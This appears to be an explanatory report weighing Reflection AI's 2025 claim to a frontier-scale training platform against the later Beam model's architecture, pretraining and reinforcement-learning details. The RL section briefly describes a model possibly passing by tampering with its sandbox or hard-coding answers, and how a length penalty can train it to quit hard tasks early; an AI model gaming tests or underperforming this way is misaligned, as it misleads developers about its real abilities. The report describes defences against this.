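# Reflection AI's 2025 claim to a frontier-scale training platform

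## What Reflection AI claimed in October 2025

Reflection AI is a US startup that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 9 October 2025, it announced a $2 billion funding round. The company, then about 60 people, also said it had built its own training platform, the software and working methods that run model training across thousands of chips. It said it could use this platform to train very large models of a kind that only the top laboratories could once train.

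Outsiders had very little to check this claim against. A training platform is internal software, so people outside the company can judge it only by the models it produces or by what its builders write about it. Reflection published neither a model of its own nor a technical paper until a year later, when it released Beam, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters.

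### From coding agents to open models

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in March 2024. Both came from Google DeepMind, where Laskin had led reward modelling for the Gemini language models and Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world Go champion in 2016 (Çıtak, *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant*, 2025). They worked out of public view until March 2025, when they emerged with $130 million from investors. At the time, they planned to build a superintelligent system for autonomous coding first, then use it as a blueprint for other work that people do on computers.

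Openness played no part in this. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that later interviewed Antonoglou, points out that the investor Lightspeed did not mention it when announcing its backing that spring. By October, openness was Reflection's main message. The company said it would now build "frontier open intelligence accessible to all", and investors valued it at $8 billion, up from $545 million seven months earlier.

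Antonoglou gave Turing Post a technical reason for the change in direction. He said that for reinforcement learning at the frontier, "you need an extremely powerful base model to post ...", meaning a strong general model to start from. He thought Llama 4, Meta's 2025 open-weight release, was not particularly strong, which left Western developers without a good enough open base model, so Reflection would have to make one.

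This reason is sensible, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time, and a model that never solves a hard task gives it no successes to reinforce. But the reason was offered in hindsight, in an interview published in March 2026, and there was also a commercial motive. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025) summarises an interview Laskin gave the day after the announcement. He described companies that felt unable to use models from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, because of legal and compliance worries, and that would buy help with an American equivalent.

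Whatever the mix of motives, the turn to making base models meant Reflection had to do pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and it had never shown in public that it could. A company that sells coding agents can avoid pretraining by doing reinforcement learning on somebody else's model.

### Pretraining, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each prediction leads to a small correction of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold a great deal of general knowledge and skill. The result, called a base model, continues text well but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or carry out tasks.

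A mixture-of-experts (MoE) design lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in the computation for each token. In a dense network, each token passes through all the parameters. In an MoE model, many of the layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up g_i(x) · E_i(x) over the chosen experts, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i for token x and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. An MoE model's size is therefore described by both its total parameters and its active parameters, which are those that process any one token. Beam has 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters, so each token uses less than a twentieth of the model.

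Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In a coding rollout, the model might read a bug report, edit files and run commands inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), after which the project's tests would score the result.

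MoE models and RL are each hard to run on thousands of chips, and each makes the other harder. A very large MoE model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the experts over many, and at every MoE layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their chips fall behind while the rest sit idle. RL adds a second workload, because the system has to generate rollouts as well as update the parameters. After each update, it has to send the new parameters, possibly hundreds of billions of them, to the chips that generate rollouts. Some rollouts finish in seconds and others take far longer, so keeping the chips busy is itself a scheduling problem.

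Combining the two techniques also makes one problem worse than it is with either alone. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model usually perform the same calculation with slightly different rounding. In a dense network this changes a token's probability only slightly, but in an MoE model it can make the router choose a different expert, so the training program evaluates the token with partly different parameters from those that produced it. Common RL methods use the ratio of the two probabilities, p_train(token) / p_generate(token), to correct for how much the model has changed since it made the attempt. When that ratio is off for reasons unrelated to learning, the updates become noisy and the training run can collapse.

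So Reflection had claimed something difficult but not unprecedented. As Çıtak notes, DeepSeek, and later the makers of the Qwen and Kimi models, had already trained and released large MoE models. The phrase "once thought possible" in Reflection's announcement is consistent with this.

### The announcement, claim by claim

In a post on the social network X, which Çıtak quotes, the company described its LLM and reinforcement learning platform as "capable of training massive Mixture-of-Experts (MoEs) models at frontier scale". It went on to say that it had seen the approach work in autonomous coding and would now bring it to "general agentic reasoning", meaning longer tasks in which a model plans, acts and uses tools. A reader who wants to test this has at least five separate claims to deal with:

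1. The platform exists, and Reflection built it.
2. It can train massive MoE models.
3. It can do reinforcement learning on a large scale.
4. It works at frontier scale.
5. The approach had already proved itself in autonomous coding.

The claim to have built the platform is the easiest to believe but also the hardest to interpret, because practically every laboratory assembles its training software partly from public components, and "built" can mean anything from creating a new system to carefully assembling existing ones. The company wrote that it had built the platform, but SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025), published the same day, described Reflection as still "building and maintaining" it.

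Reflection described a platform "capable of" training massive MoE models, but did not say it had trained one. A finished model of that type would confirm the claim if Reflection had trained it from scratch on its own platform. A finished model would be weaker evidence for the reinforcement learning claim, because the weights don't show how many rollouts went into them or how smoothly the system ran. Establishing that would require a technical account with numbers.

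"Frontier scale" is the vaguest part of the claim. The company did not specify a number of chips, parameters or arithmetic operations, and a training run that matched those of the leading labs in October 2025 might be comparatively small a year later. A fair test of the claim therefore has to fix a date and a measure.

Unlike the others, the coding claim concerns the past. If Reflection trained a good model in 2026, that would show that the platform worked then and make the earlier statement more credible, but it could not show what the company had already achieved in coding by October 2025.

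Laskin gave further details, some of them in an interview with the news site TechCrunch. According to Çıtak, he said that the company had a team of about 60, mostly researchers and engineers working on infrastructure, data and algorithms, and that it had secured a compute cluster. It planned to release a frontier language model in 2026 and expected to train it on "tens of trillions of tokens". These claims are more concrete than the announcement, but also more modest. Securing a cluster means having access to chips, and Laskin gave neither their number nor their type. The model and its data were still plans, which suggests that Reflection had not yet done the large pretraining run that would fully test the platform when it announced that the platform could do it.

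### What outsiders could check

The October 2025 claim came with no model, paper or benchmark result, and none had appeared five months later. In March 2026, Turing Post found two posts on Reflection AI's blog and no models or datasets on its account on Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. The company's *Research* page presented work that team members had done before they joined. TBPN Digest notes that the company was not disclosing specifics about reinforcement learning, the part of the platform in which the founders had the longest experience.

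The team's record was still evidence for the claim. Adhimi's *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence* reports that the company had hired people from the projects behind PaLM, Gemini, AlphaCode and ChatGPT, so some of its engineers had probably helped to run training on this scale. But they had done so inside companies with mature infrastructure and many colleagues to maintain it. Reflection claimed to have rebuilt that infrastructure at a startup of 60 people, which is a different job.

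The other thing outsiders could look at was Asimov, a coding product that Reflection had launched in July 2025 to a waitlist of selected teams. It was an odd fit for a claim about autonomous coding because it was built to answer engineers' questions about a large codebase. Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* describes many small agents, called "retrievers", that search the code, the documentation and the team's chat history. They pass what they find to one large reasoning agent, the "combiner", which writes the answer. The company argued that software has to understand code extremely well before it can write code extremely well.

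Reflection reported that in a blind test, maintainers of large open-source projects preferred Asimov's answers to those of other coding products 60 to 80 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov* describes the survey as internal and non-independent, and gives the figures as 82 percent for Asimov and 63 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those figures add up to 145 percent, so they cannot be shares of the same vote. They may be the percentages of comparisons Asimov won against two different rivals, which would roughly match Reflection's range.

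Whose models Asimov used matters for the platform claim, but accounts differ. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Reflection, wrote in its launch text, *Reflection AI Launches Asimov*, that the release was "powered by third-party models" while Reflection was training its own. The Decoder reported that Asimov ran on open-source models that Reflection had trained further, using reinforcement learning on human-annotated and synthetic data. Both accounts can be true if "third-party" means only that someone else made the base models.

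If Reflection used other companies' models unchanged, the blind test measured how well it had designed a search-and-answer product and had no bearing on the training platform. If The Decoder's version is right, Reflection had working RL software by the summer of 2025 and had used it on real models. That would be some evidence for the platform, but the size of those models and how much training they got would still be unknown. On either account, Reflection did not do the pretraining itself.

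This weakens the coding claim without refuting it. The company was describing its own experience when it wrote that it had seen its approach work "first-hand", and it may well have had internal coding models that never went into a product. Both accounts of Asimov mention models in development, and three months passed between Asimov's launch and the announcement. But with $2 billion of new money and growing impatience around it, the company had every reason to show a strong coding model if it had one, and by March 2026 it had shown none. It may have preferred to wait for the general model. More likely, whatever it had in October 2025 encouraged the team but wasn't good enough to release.

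### Who believed it, and what they were welcoming

The first outside reactions were warm. The best-known came from David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, and Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Both men were responding to Reflection's plan for open models, not its training platform, and neither vouched for the technology. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China’s AI Edge* (2025) reports that Sacks was pleased to see more American open-source models, for which he saw worldwide demand because of their cost, customisability and control. According to remio's *How Reflection AI Is Changing the Frontier AI Landscape*, Delangue also welcomed the news but said Reflection now had to share its work quickly.

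Most of those who repeated the technical claim had a connection to the company. *Reflection*, a profile by the investor Lightspeed, credits the team with "advancing large-scale reinforcement learning and LLM infrastructure". WSGR, the law firm that advised Reflection on the funding round, repeated the company's sentence about massive MoE models on its website almost word for word, as fact. eWeek did the same, in an article that also wrongly says the company was founded seven months earlier, which is when it came out of stealth. Adhimi was more careful and wrote that the company "claims to have developed" the platform.

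The investors' confidence deserves a little weight, because they may have seen results that the public had not. But they also gained from other people believing the claim, and none of them published any such results. All these repetitions come from the one announcement, so seeing the claim in five places in October 2025 gave a reader no more evidence than seeing it once.

### What would stay closed

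Press reports disagreed about how much Reflection had promised to share. Çıtak wrote that the training stack (the platform) was "to be made open for all". According to eWeek, Reflection would publish its models' weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines proprietary. Turing Post traces this narrower promise to Laskin's interview with TechCrunch.

The narrower promise is the more reliable account of what Reflection offered. It comes from the chief executive and fits the wording of the post on X, where "accessible to all" describes the intelligence that the company was building. In the next sentence, the company described the training stack as something it had already built, but did not offer to share it. A reporter could easily conflate the two. The narrower promise also fits Reflection's later release of Beam, which included the weights and tools for deployment and customisation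 but not the full training pipeline or pretraining data.

Meta and Mistral have released models on similar terms. Still, these terms fit poorly with Reflection's argument for openness, because its announcement said the answer to AI safety was "rigorous science conducted in the open", as Adhimi quotes it. Prime Intellect, another startup, has been much more open with the same combination of techniques. Its *INTELLECT-3* is an MoE model of more than 100 billion parameters, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Prime Intellect published the training software, datasets, RL environments and evaluations together with the weights. Anyone can download the stack and test whether it works. Reflection never offered that for its own platform, so outsiders would have to infer how good the platform was from the model and from whatever the company chose to write about training it.

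## Pretraining a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model

Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, a year and a week after it announced its training platform. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the weights were posted on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* that early-access users had been able to try it since 5 October. Reflection met Laskin's target of a 2026 release, although FutureSearch's median forecast in August had been 25 January 2027.

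Anyone who downloads Beam's weights can confirm that it is a very large MoE model, but can learn much less from them about how Reflection trained it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in November, is the main source on the training. It covers the design, the data and the daily running of the cluster.

### The architecture and the parameter count

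Beam represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes it through 52 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block is an ordinary dense network in three layers, and in the other 49 it consists of 256 experts and a router.

Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts because each token has to be compared with every token before it. Beam therefore uses five local attention layers for each global one. Local layers cover a window of only the last 512 tokens, while global layers can cover the whole text, so most layers store a small, fixed amount of data however long the text becomes.

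In Reflection's MoE layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier MoE model, also uses eight of 256, as Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* notes. But Reflection left out the shared expert that DeepSeek-V3 uses to process every token.

These dimensions are enough to check the model's advertised size. Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each turn the token's 5,120 numbers into 2,560, and the third turns the result back into 5,120. That makes 3 × 5,120 × 2,560, or about 39.3 million parameters per expert. With 256 experts in each of 49 layers, the experts total 493 billion parameters. A single token uses only eight experts per layer, or 15.4 billion parameters across all 49 layers.

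Attention adds about 105 million parameters per layer, including a gate that can reduce its output. The remaining parameters are in the dense blocks, the routers and the two tables that convert between tokens and numbers.

| Part of the network | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 49 layers | 493.25 | 15.41 |
| Attention in 52 layers | 5.45 | 5.45 |
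| Feed-forward blocks in 3 dense layers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Input and output token tables | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Routers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Sum** | **501.3** | **23.4** |

Both sums match the published figures. More than 98 percent of the parameters are in the experts, so whether Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model in any useful sense depends on whether it learned to use all of the experts during training. Beam's dimensions also make it unlikely that Reflection simply continued training somebody else's model, since none of the open models that Reflection compares with Beam has the same total or active size.

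### Keeping 256 experts in use

Routers and experts learn together, which tends to create a feedback loop. Early in the run, a few experts happen to receive slightly more tokens than the others. They learn faster as a result, so the router scores them higher and sends them still more. If nothing interrupts this loop, a few experts process most of the tokens, many others learn almost nothing, and the chips that hold them sit idle.

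One remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. But a strong penalty pushes the router away from the experts that would best predict the next token. Reflection relied mainly on a gentler method, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and DeepSeek adopted. Each expert i has a bias b_i, and the router picks the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where s_i is the router's score for that expert. The training software regularly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts are picked, since the weights used to combine their outputs come from s_i alone. Reflection also kept a penalty, with a small coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴, to even out the loads within each sequence.

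This still left a problem late in the run. By then the routing has mostly settled, but biases that keep moving in steps of the same size can unsettle it again. Reflection therefore made the steps shrink along a cosine curve:

η(t) = ½ · η_max · [1 + cos(π · max(0, (t − T_w) / (T − T_w)))]

Here η(t) is the size of the bias update at training step t, T is the total number of steps and T_w is the number of warm-up steps. During warm-up the update stays at its maximum, η_max = 0.001, so that the loads even out quickly. It then falls to half that value midway through the remaining steps and to zero at the end.

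By the end of pretraining, the load was very close to balanced, with the busiest expert in a layer handling 1.04 times an even share of the tokens, averaged over the MoE layers. One or two layers could have been less balanced than this average, but it rules out a general collapse onto a few experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* credits the cosine schedule with a significant improvement but includes no comparison run without it, so the schedule's contribution is harder to judge.

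Depth causes a different kind of instability. Every attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, and over 104 such blocks the numbers in that total can grow until training becomes erratic. Adding n independent outputs of similar size gives a total about √n times as large as one of them. So Reflection divides by exactly that factor:

x_n = (1/√n) · (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

where h_n is the output of block n and x_n is the rescaled total. This keeps the numbers at roughly the same size from the bottom of the network to the top.

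### Testing changes on a ladder of smaller models

A laboratory can't test every idea on a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Before training Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters, Reflection tested its ideas on what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Within each experiment, Reflection trained every model on the ladder on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

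The company first trained an unmodified baseline at each size and fitted a curve to the results, L(C) = a·C^b + c. L is the model's prediction error on text held back from training, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are fitted constants, with b negative because error falls as computation grows. It then trained the ladder again with one change and calculated the change's compute efficiency:

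CE = (1/C) · ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

Compute efficiency is the computation that the baseline would have needed to reach the modified model's error, divided by the computation that the modified model used. If the baseline would have needed 1.1 × 10²¹ operations to match a modified model that used 1.0 × 10²¹, the compute efficiency is 1.1. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 percent as noise. It adopted a change only if the gain held up across the ladder and the change did not harm stability or later test results.

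One of the larger gains came from choosing better web pages. Reflection trained its own classifier to rank pages by quality, and models trained on its selection had a compute efficiency of 1.35 on general web text, relative to models trained on data ranked by DCLM's widely used open classifier. Showing models the better pages more often added roughly another 10 percent. The company also used the same test on new chips and low-level software to check that the error stayed the same, since a change could mean that the new hardware was corrupting calculations.

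Results from small models can be misleading in this kind of test because small models need less text. A small model might see each document only once, while the final model will see many of them two or three times. Reflection therefore shrank the data in proportion, so that the small models repeated each source about as often as Beam would.

The ladder correctly predicted the final error of Beam's base model across four orders of magnitude in computation. This supports the platform claim better than a good final score alone would, because a company can reach a good score through luck or brute force. Predicting the outcome of its largest run suggests that Reflection understood what its software was doing.

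### 23.8 trillion tokens

Laskin had expected to train on "tens of trillions of tokens", and Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion. These came from 13.7 trillion unique tokens, so Reflection used each one 1.73 times on average. Code and English web pages each made up about 35 percent of the total, science and mathematics 24 percent, and web pages in other languages 5 percent. Reflection repeated the code 2.3 times on average, which fits its plan to turn Beam into a coding agent.

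Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The English pages among these held about 111 trillion tokens, which further filtering reduced to 9.7 trillion. The company separated out technical pages before filtering because the standard rules for web text reject equations and code as low-quality. Those rules would have removed between 80 and 88 percent of the tokens in its final selection of technical web pages.

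Reflection also fixed the order of the data before the run began. This let engineers check the whole mixture in advance and resume training at the same point in the sequence after a crash.

### Do the figures for the run add up?

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These come in racks of 72, and the company used 64 in each, keeping the other eight as spares that could do less urgent work until needed. It placed the experts so that tokens travelled between them only within a rack, where connections are much faster than between racks.

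The *Beam Model Technical Report* states in its introduction that the run took "under four weeks", with 92.3 percent goodput towards the end and 21 percent MFU. Goodput is the share of running time that advances training rather than being lost to failures and restarts. MFU (model FLOPs utilisation) is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic throughput used for the model's own calculations.

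A standard rule allows a check. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Beam that gives:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Reflection did most of the arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format. It gives each chip's peak BF16 speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second, which comes to 1.38 × 10¹⁹ per second for all 6,144 chips. At 21 percent of that speed, the run would take 13.3 days, or 14.4 days with 92.3 percent goodput.

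Reflection gives the run's duration as 21.9 days, which doesn't match the headline numbers because they describe the run at its best. The 21 percent is the speed during steady running, and the average was 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 92.3 percent over the final fifth of the steps and 77.0 percent over the whole run.

With the full-run averages, the calculation gives 20.2 days. That leaves a gap of about 8 percent, which is small for a calculation this rough. The 1.7 days for which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes would account for the gap almost exactly, but its goodput figure already seems to count them as lost time. For the final fifth of the run, 3.4 days at 92.3 percent goodput implies an MFU of about 18 percent, in line with the reported average.

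So the detailed figures are believable, but the introduction makes the run look better than it was. Even in steady operation, almost four-fifths of the chips' theoretical capacity went unused. Some unused capacity is normal, particularly with MoE models. It makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't make the model worse.

The Decoder reports that Arcee AI, another small American startup, completed a similar run, training an MoE model with about 400 billion parameters on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in 33 days. Reflection used about twice as many chip-days to train a model with nearly twice as many active parameters.

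### One failure every five hours

The run recovered from 103 interruptions, or roughly one every five hours. Some power failures took out the entire fleet. When network cards were faulty, a bug in Nvidia's communication software kept the errors from being reported, so the job hung until a timer killed it. The job also crashed once when the credentials that gave it access to other systems expired. Engineers had already written a fix for this, but too late to include it in the software version they had frozen for the run.

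When a training process failed, the whole job had to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Each checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes, and Reflection saved one every 250 steps, or about every 12 minutes. A separate program wrote it to storage while training continued. After a failure, the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the cluster took another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed. Nineteen times, it crashed again before fully recovering. Altogether, a typical restart set training back by about an hour.

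Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the run with all the fixes it had accumulated, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. The platform was evidently still maturing during its most important job, and the engineers improved it quickly.

All this is hard to reconcile with the company's claim of "practically zero cluster downtime" at the release, reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). At 77 percent goodput, about five of the 21.9 days did not advance the model, including time the cluster spent on other work.

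Some problems appeared only because the cluster was so large. With about 6,000 chips, collecting measurements of the model's health took around 15 seconds per step, while the training step took about two and a half seconds by the figures above. Reflection wrote a new system that combined the measurements before sending them, which cut the time to about one second, and then collected them only every tenth step. Building a training platform ought to involve this sort of work, which a company that had only run small experiments would hardly have needed to do.

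### Midtraining and the million-token context

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Reflection added a stage it calls midtraining, which concentrates on harder material and longer texts. In the first part of this stage, Reflection trained Beam on 850 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000. Nearly half of this material covered coding skills and 30 percent was science and mathematics, much of it rewritten by other models into exercises, worked solutions and tutorials. One-tenth came from the pretraining data, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

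Reflection also switched off its carefully tuned load balancing because the new data was more specialised, and forcing all experts to take equal shares of it made the model worse. Letting the router continue to learn was enough to keep the loads stable.

The second part used another 100 billion tokens and extended the context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, to about 512,000 tokens. Half of the data was naturally long material such as books and whole code repositories. Training on long texts tended to weaken other abilities, so Reflection tried different mixtures and settled on one that took 35 percent of its tokens from earlier stages.

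The company advertises a context of one million tokens, twice the length used in training. It cites results on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, where Beam's base model continued to work at that length. The design gives some reason to expect this, because the global attention layers have no explicit encoding of position and so don't have to process position numbers absent from training. A length correction multiplies their attention scores by (1 + p/2048)^0.1, where p is the token's position, but this factor grows by only about 7 percent between 512,000 and one million. RULER is still much simpler than working through a million tokens of real code, so the trained length of 512,000 is the safer figure.

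### How much of the platform was Reflection's own

Reflection's training software, Unicron, began as a version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public framework for training large models. Reflection acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The library that moves tokens between experts is an Nvidia version of DeepSeek's DeepEP, and attention is computed with the public FlashAttention-4. The mix of local and global attention follows Google's Gemma models, and the method for repeating high-quality web pages comes from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published their data recipe.

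On top of this, Reflection added the shrinking bias updates, the rescaling of the running total, its own system for assigning jobs to chips, and the checkpointing and measurement software. It is fair to say Reflection "built" the platform if the word means substantial engineering on a public foundation. Borrowing this much helps explain how a young company could get a run of this size to work.

Reflection pretrained Beam on a later and much extended version of whatever platform it had in October 2025. The papers on FlashAttention-4 and on the version of the scaling ladder that Reflection cites came out in 2026, as did the Arcee paper from which it took a detail of how to initialise the network. While developing Beam, the company also moved to a new generation of chips and increased the size of its models by orders of magnitude. According to Deutscher, it trained Beam on machines from a rental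 deal reported only a few months before the launch.

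## Reinforcement learning with 100 million task attempts

After midtraining, Reflection trained two copies of Beam separately. One, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the agentic teacher, learned to solve hard problems and carry out long tasks with tools. The other, called the alignment teacher, learned to follow instructions, converse well and refuse dangerous requests. Reflection then merged what they had learned into the model it released. The agentic teacher's training is the large run that is relevant to the 2025 claim.

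That training began with a short round of worked examples, mainly to teach the model the format for calling tools. For the reinforcement learning itself, Reflection collected several million tasks from public datasets, vendors and its own generators, then kept just under a million of the hardest and cleanest.

### One attempt from start to finish

Many of the software tasks come from real changes to existing code. An AI agent takes the repository as it was before a change, describes the problem, and packages both with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new.

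A control service coordinates the attempts, and a program called a rollout worker runs each one. The worker sends the problem to the inference service, a large group of chips that run copies of the model. When the model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, the worker carries it out in a sandbox and returns the result. The sandbox's files and running programs persist between turns, so the model can work on the problem step by step.

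Once the model submits its solution, the platform copies only the changed code into a separate environment and runs hidden tests there. This stops the model from passing by tampering with the sandbox it worked in. If the tests pass, a judge (a separate language model that doesn't change during training) looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers. A solution the judge rejects counts as a failure.

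Reflection describes its learning method as "GRPO-style". GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. In its standard form, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. A group in which every attempt gets the same score has nothing to teach, so Reflection removed tasks that the model nearly always or almost never solved. The company has not published its full training objective, so it is unclear how far its version departs from the standard one.

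The training service gathers finished groups into batches, updates the parameters and makes the new version available to the inference chips.

### Training without waiting for the slowest attempt

The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 percent took over an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. If the platform had waited for every attempt in a batch, thousands of chips would have stood idle. Reflection therefore used asynchronous RL, in which the inference chips keep generating attempts while the training chips update the model.

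The inference chips switch to new parameters in the middle of an attempt, so one version of the model may start a bug fix and another finish it. This keeps the chips busy, but the model learns partly from choices that older versions made. On average, a token was five versions old when the training service used it. Reflection recorded the version behind every token and found that the largest part of this lag arose because some attempts at a task progressed much faster than other attempts at the same task.

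The platform set no hard limit on a token's age. Engineers controlled token age by starting fewer new attempts when the lag grew, and the platform discarded attempts that ran past a deadline for their type of task. Those deadlines probably removed some of the hardest and most instructive attempts.

Reflection gives no formula for correcting the effect of old versions. It does describe a correction for how the model picks tokens. During an attempt, the model chooses only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 99 percent of the probability, because one freak token can derail hours of work. The training service has to use the same shortlist or its probabilities won't match. Written as a formula, the correction is

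p_train(token) = π(token) / Σ π(v), summed over all v in N

where N is the shortlist recorded during the attempt and π is the probability under the current model.

The remaining mismatch was small, with the two programs' probabilities for the same token typically differing by less than 1 percent. Right after a restart, when no attempt was out of date, Reflection measured a mismatch about 40 percent of the usual size. Old versions therefore seem to account for more than half of the usual mismatch, and differences in calculation for the rest.

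### When the two programs use different experts

In an MoE model, those differences in calculation do extra damage when they lead the two programs to send the same token to different experts.

Reflection handled this with routing replay. The inference software records which eight experts process each token in each of the 49 MoE layers, and the training software reuses those choices. The company also froze the router and used more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the most sensitive parts of the model.

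In an independent experiment on this problem, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Router Drift Control*) trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model on mathematics with asynchronous RL. Without any correction, the model improved for about 100 steps and then collapsed. Its average reward turned negative, and its answers shrank from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Routing replay prevented this collapse and raised the best score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 63.4 to 68.7 percent for 2024 and from 50.7 to 53.1 percent for 2025.

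Routing was only part of the cause. The experiment also used old attempts and generated them with 8-bit arithmetic while training in 16-bit, which widened the mismatch. A method that corrects only token probabilities also prevented the collapse.

Jin and colleagues also criticise routing replay because, when the updated model would send a token to a different expert, replay keeps that expert from learning anything from the token. In their experiment, accuracy with replay declined late in training. They got better results without replay, by discarding the 8 percent of attempts with the greatest routing disagreement and limiting the influence of tokens whose probability had changed a lot. This raised the best scores to 71.2 and 59.6 percent.

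Replay evidently worked well enough for Beam. The size of the updates stayed within a narrow range throughout the run, without the explosive growth that accompanied the collapse in the smaller experiment. Reflection has published no comparison with other methods, so it is unknown whether one of them would have produced a better model.

### How large the run was

Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips. The rollout total includes trial runs and the later merging stage. The twelve jobs in the main run processed more than 80 million rollouts. The chip count is the peak capacity, with 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generating rollouts.

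At full capacity for 28 days, the run would have used

10,500 × 24 × 28 ≈ 7.1 million chip-hours

or about 4.2 chip-minutes for each of 100 million rollouts. With 80 million it comes to 5.3. Both are probably overestimates, because the run didn't always use its peak capacity. An attempt can last 12 minutes and use far less chip time because each chip works on several attempts at once, and many of them are waiting for a command to finish. Even so, RL may have used about twice as many chip-hours as pretraining, which took 3.2 million.

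The company also reports 110,000 rollouts running at once. If that had been the average number, 100 million rollouts in four weeks would have lasted 44 minutes on average. That is hard to reconcile with a median of 12 minutes and only 2 percent lasting over an hour, so 110,000 was most likely a peak.

The reported 12-second weight update is impressive because Beam's parameters take up about a terabyte. The inference chips fetch them directly from the training chips' memory and pass them to one another, without first writing a file to storage. Each group of inference chips checks the data it received before resuming work.

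Reflection recorded 99 failures in this run, 89 of which the platform resolved automatically. Only about 16 percent of failures affected the training side and forced the whole job to restart. The platform could repair the inference side locally while training continued, an advantage that pretraining didn't have. It also saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a restart repeated very little training. But Reflection gives goodput and MFU only for pretraining and midtraining, so the overall efficiency of its RL system is unknown.

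The sandboxes ran on a separate system of more than 20 clusters because a single cluster's control software could not create them fast enough. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, cites the company's launch post for a total of about 1.3 billion sandboxes and a peak of 883,006 virtual processors. The total includes sandboxes used for evaluations and experiments, which helps explain why it far exceeds the number of rollouts.

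For comparison, the sandbox service described in *Sandman* (2026) created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and later ran as many as 11,858 at the same time. A sample of its sandboxes used about a tenth of the processor capacity they had requested. Reflection's figure of 883,006 processors also measures capacity, and actual use may have been much lower.

Even at the lower count of 80 million rollouts, this was large-scale reinforcement learning. It far exceeded anything Reflection had shown in October 2025, when its only product was a code-search tool that ran on other companies' base models.

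### Rewarding short answers without teaching the model to give up

Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks with few tokens, so it subtracted a cost for length from the score. In simplified form, the reward is

r = c − λ · n

where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failure, n is the number of tokens and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model also receives an effort setting that determines its token budget. If it uses up the budget before finishing, it gets no credit for correctness.

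This reward can train a model to stop early on hard tasks. Suppose it fails a task eight times, stopping after 500 tokens in one attempt and after 20,000 in the others. The shortest failure has the highest score in the group, so GRPO makes early stopping more likely. Making the penalty smaller doesn't necessarily help, because standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which magnifies even tiny differences.

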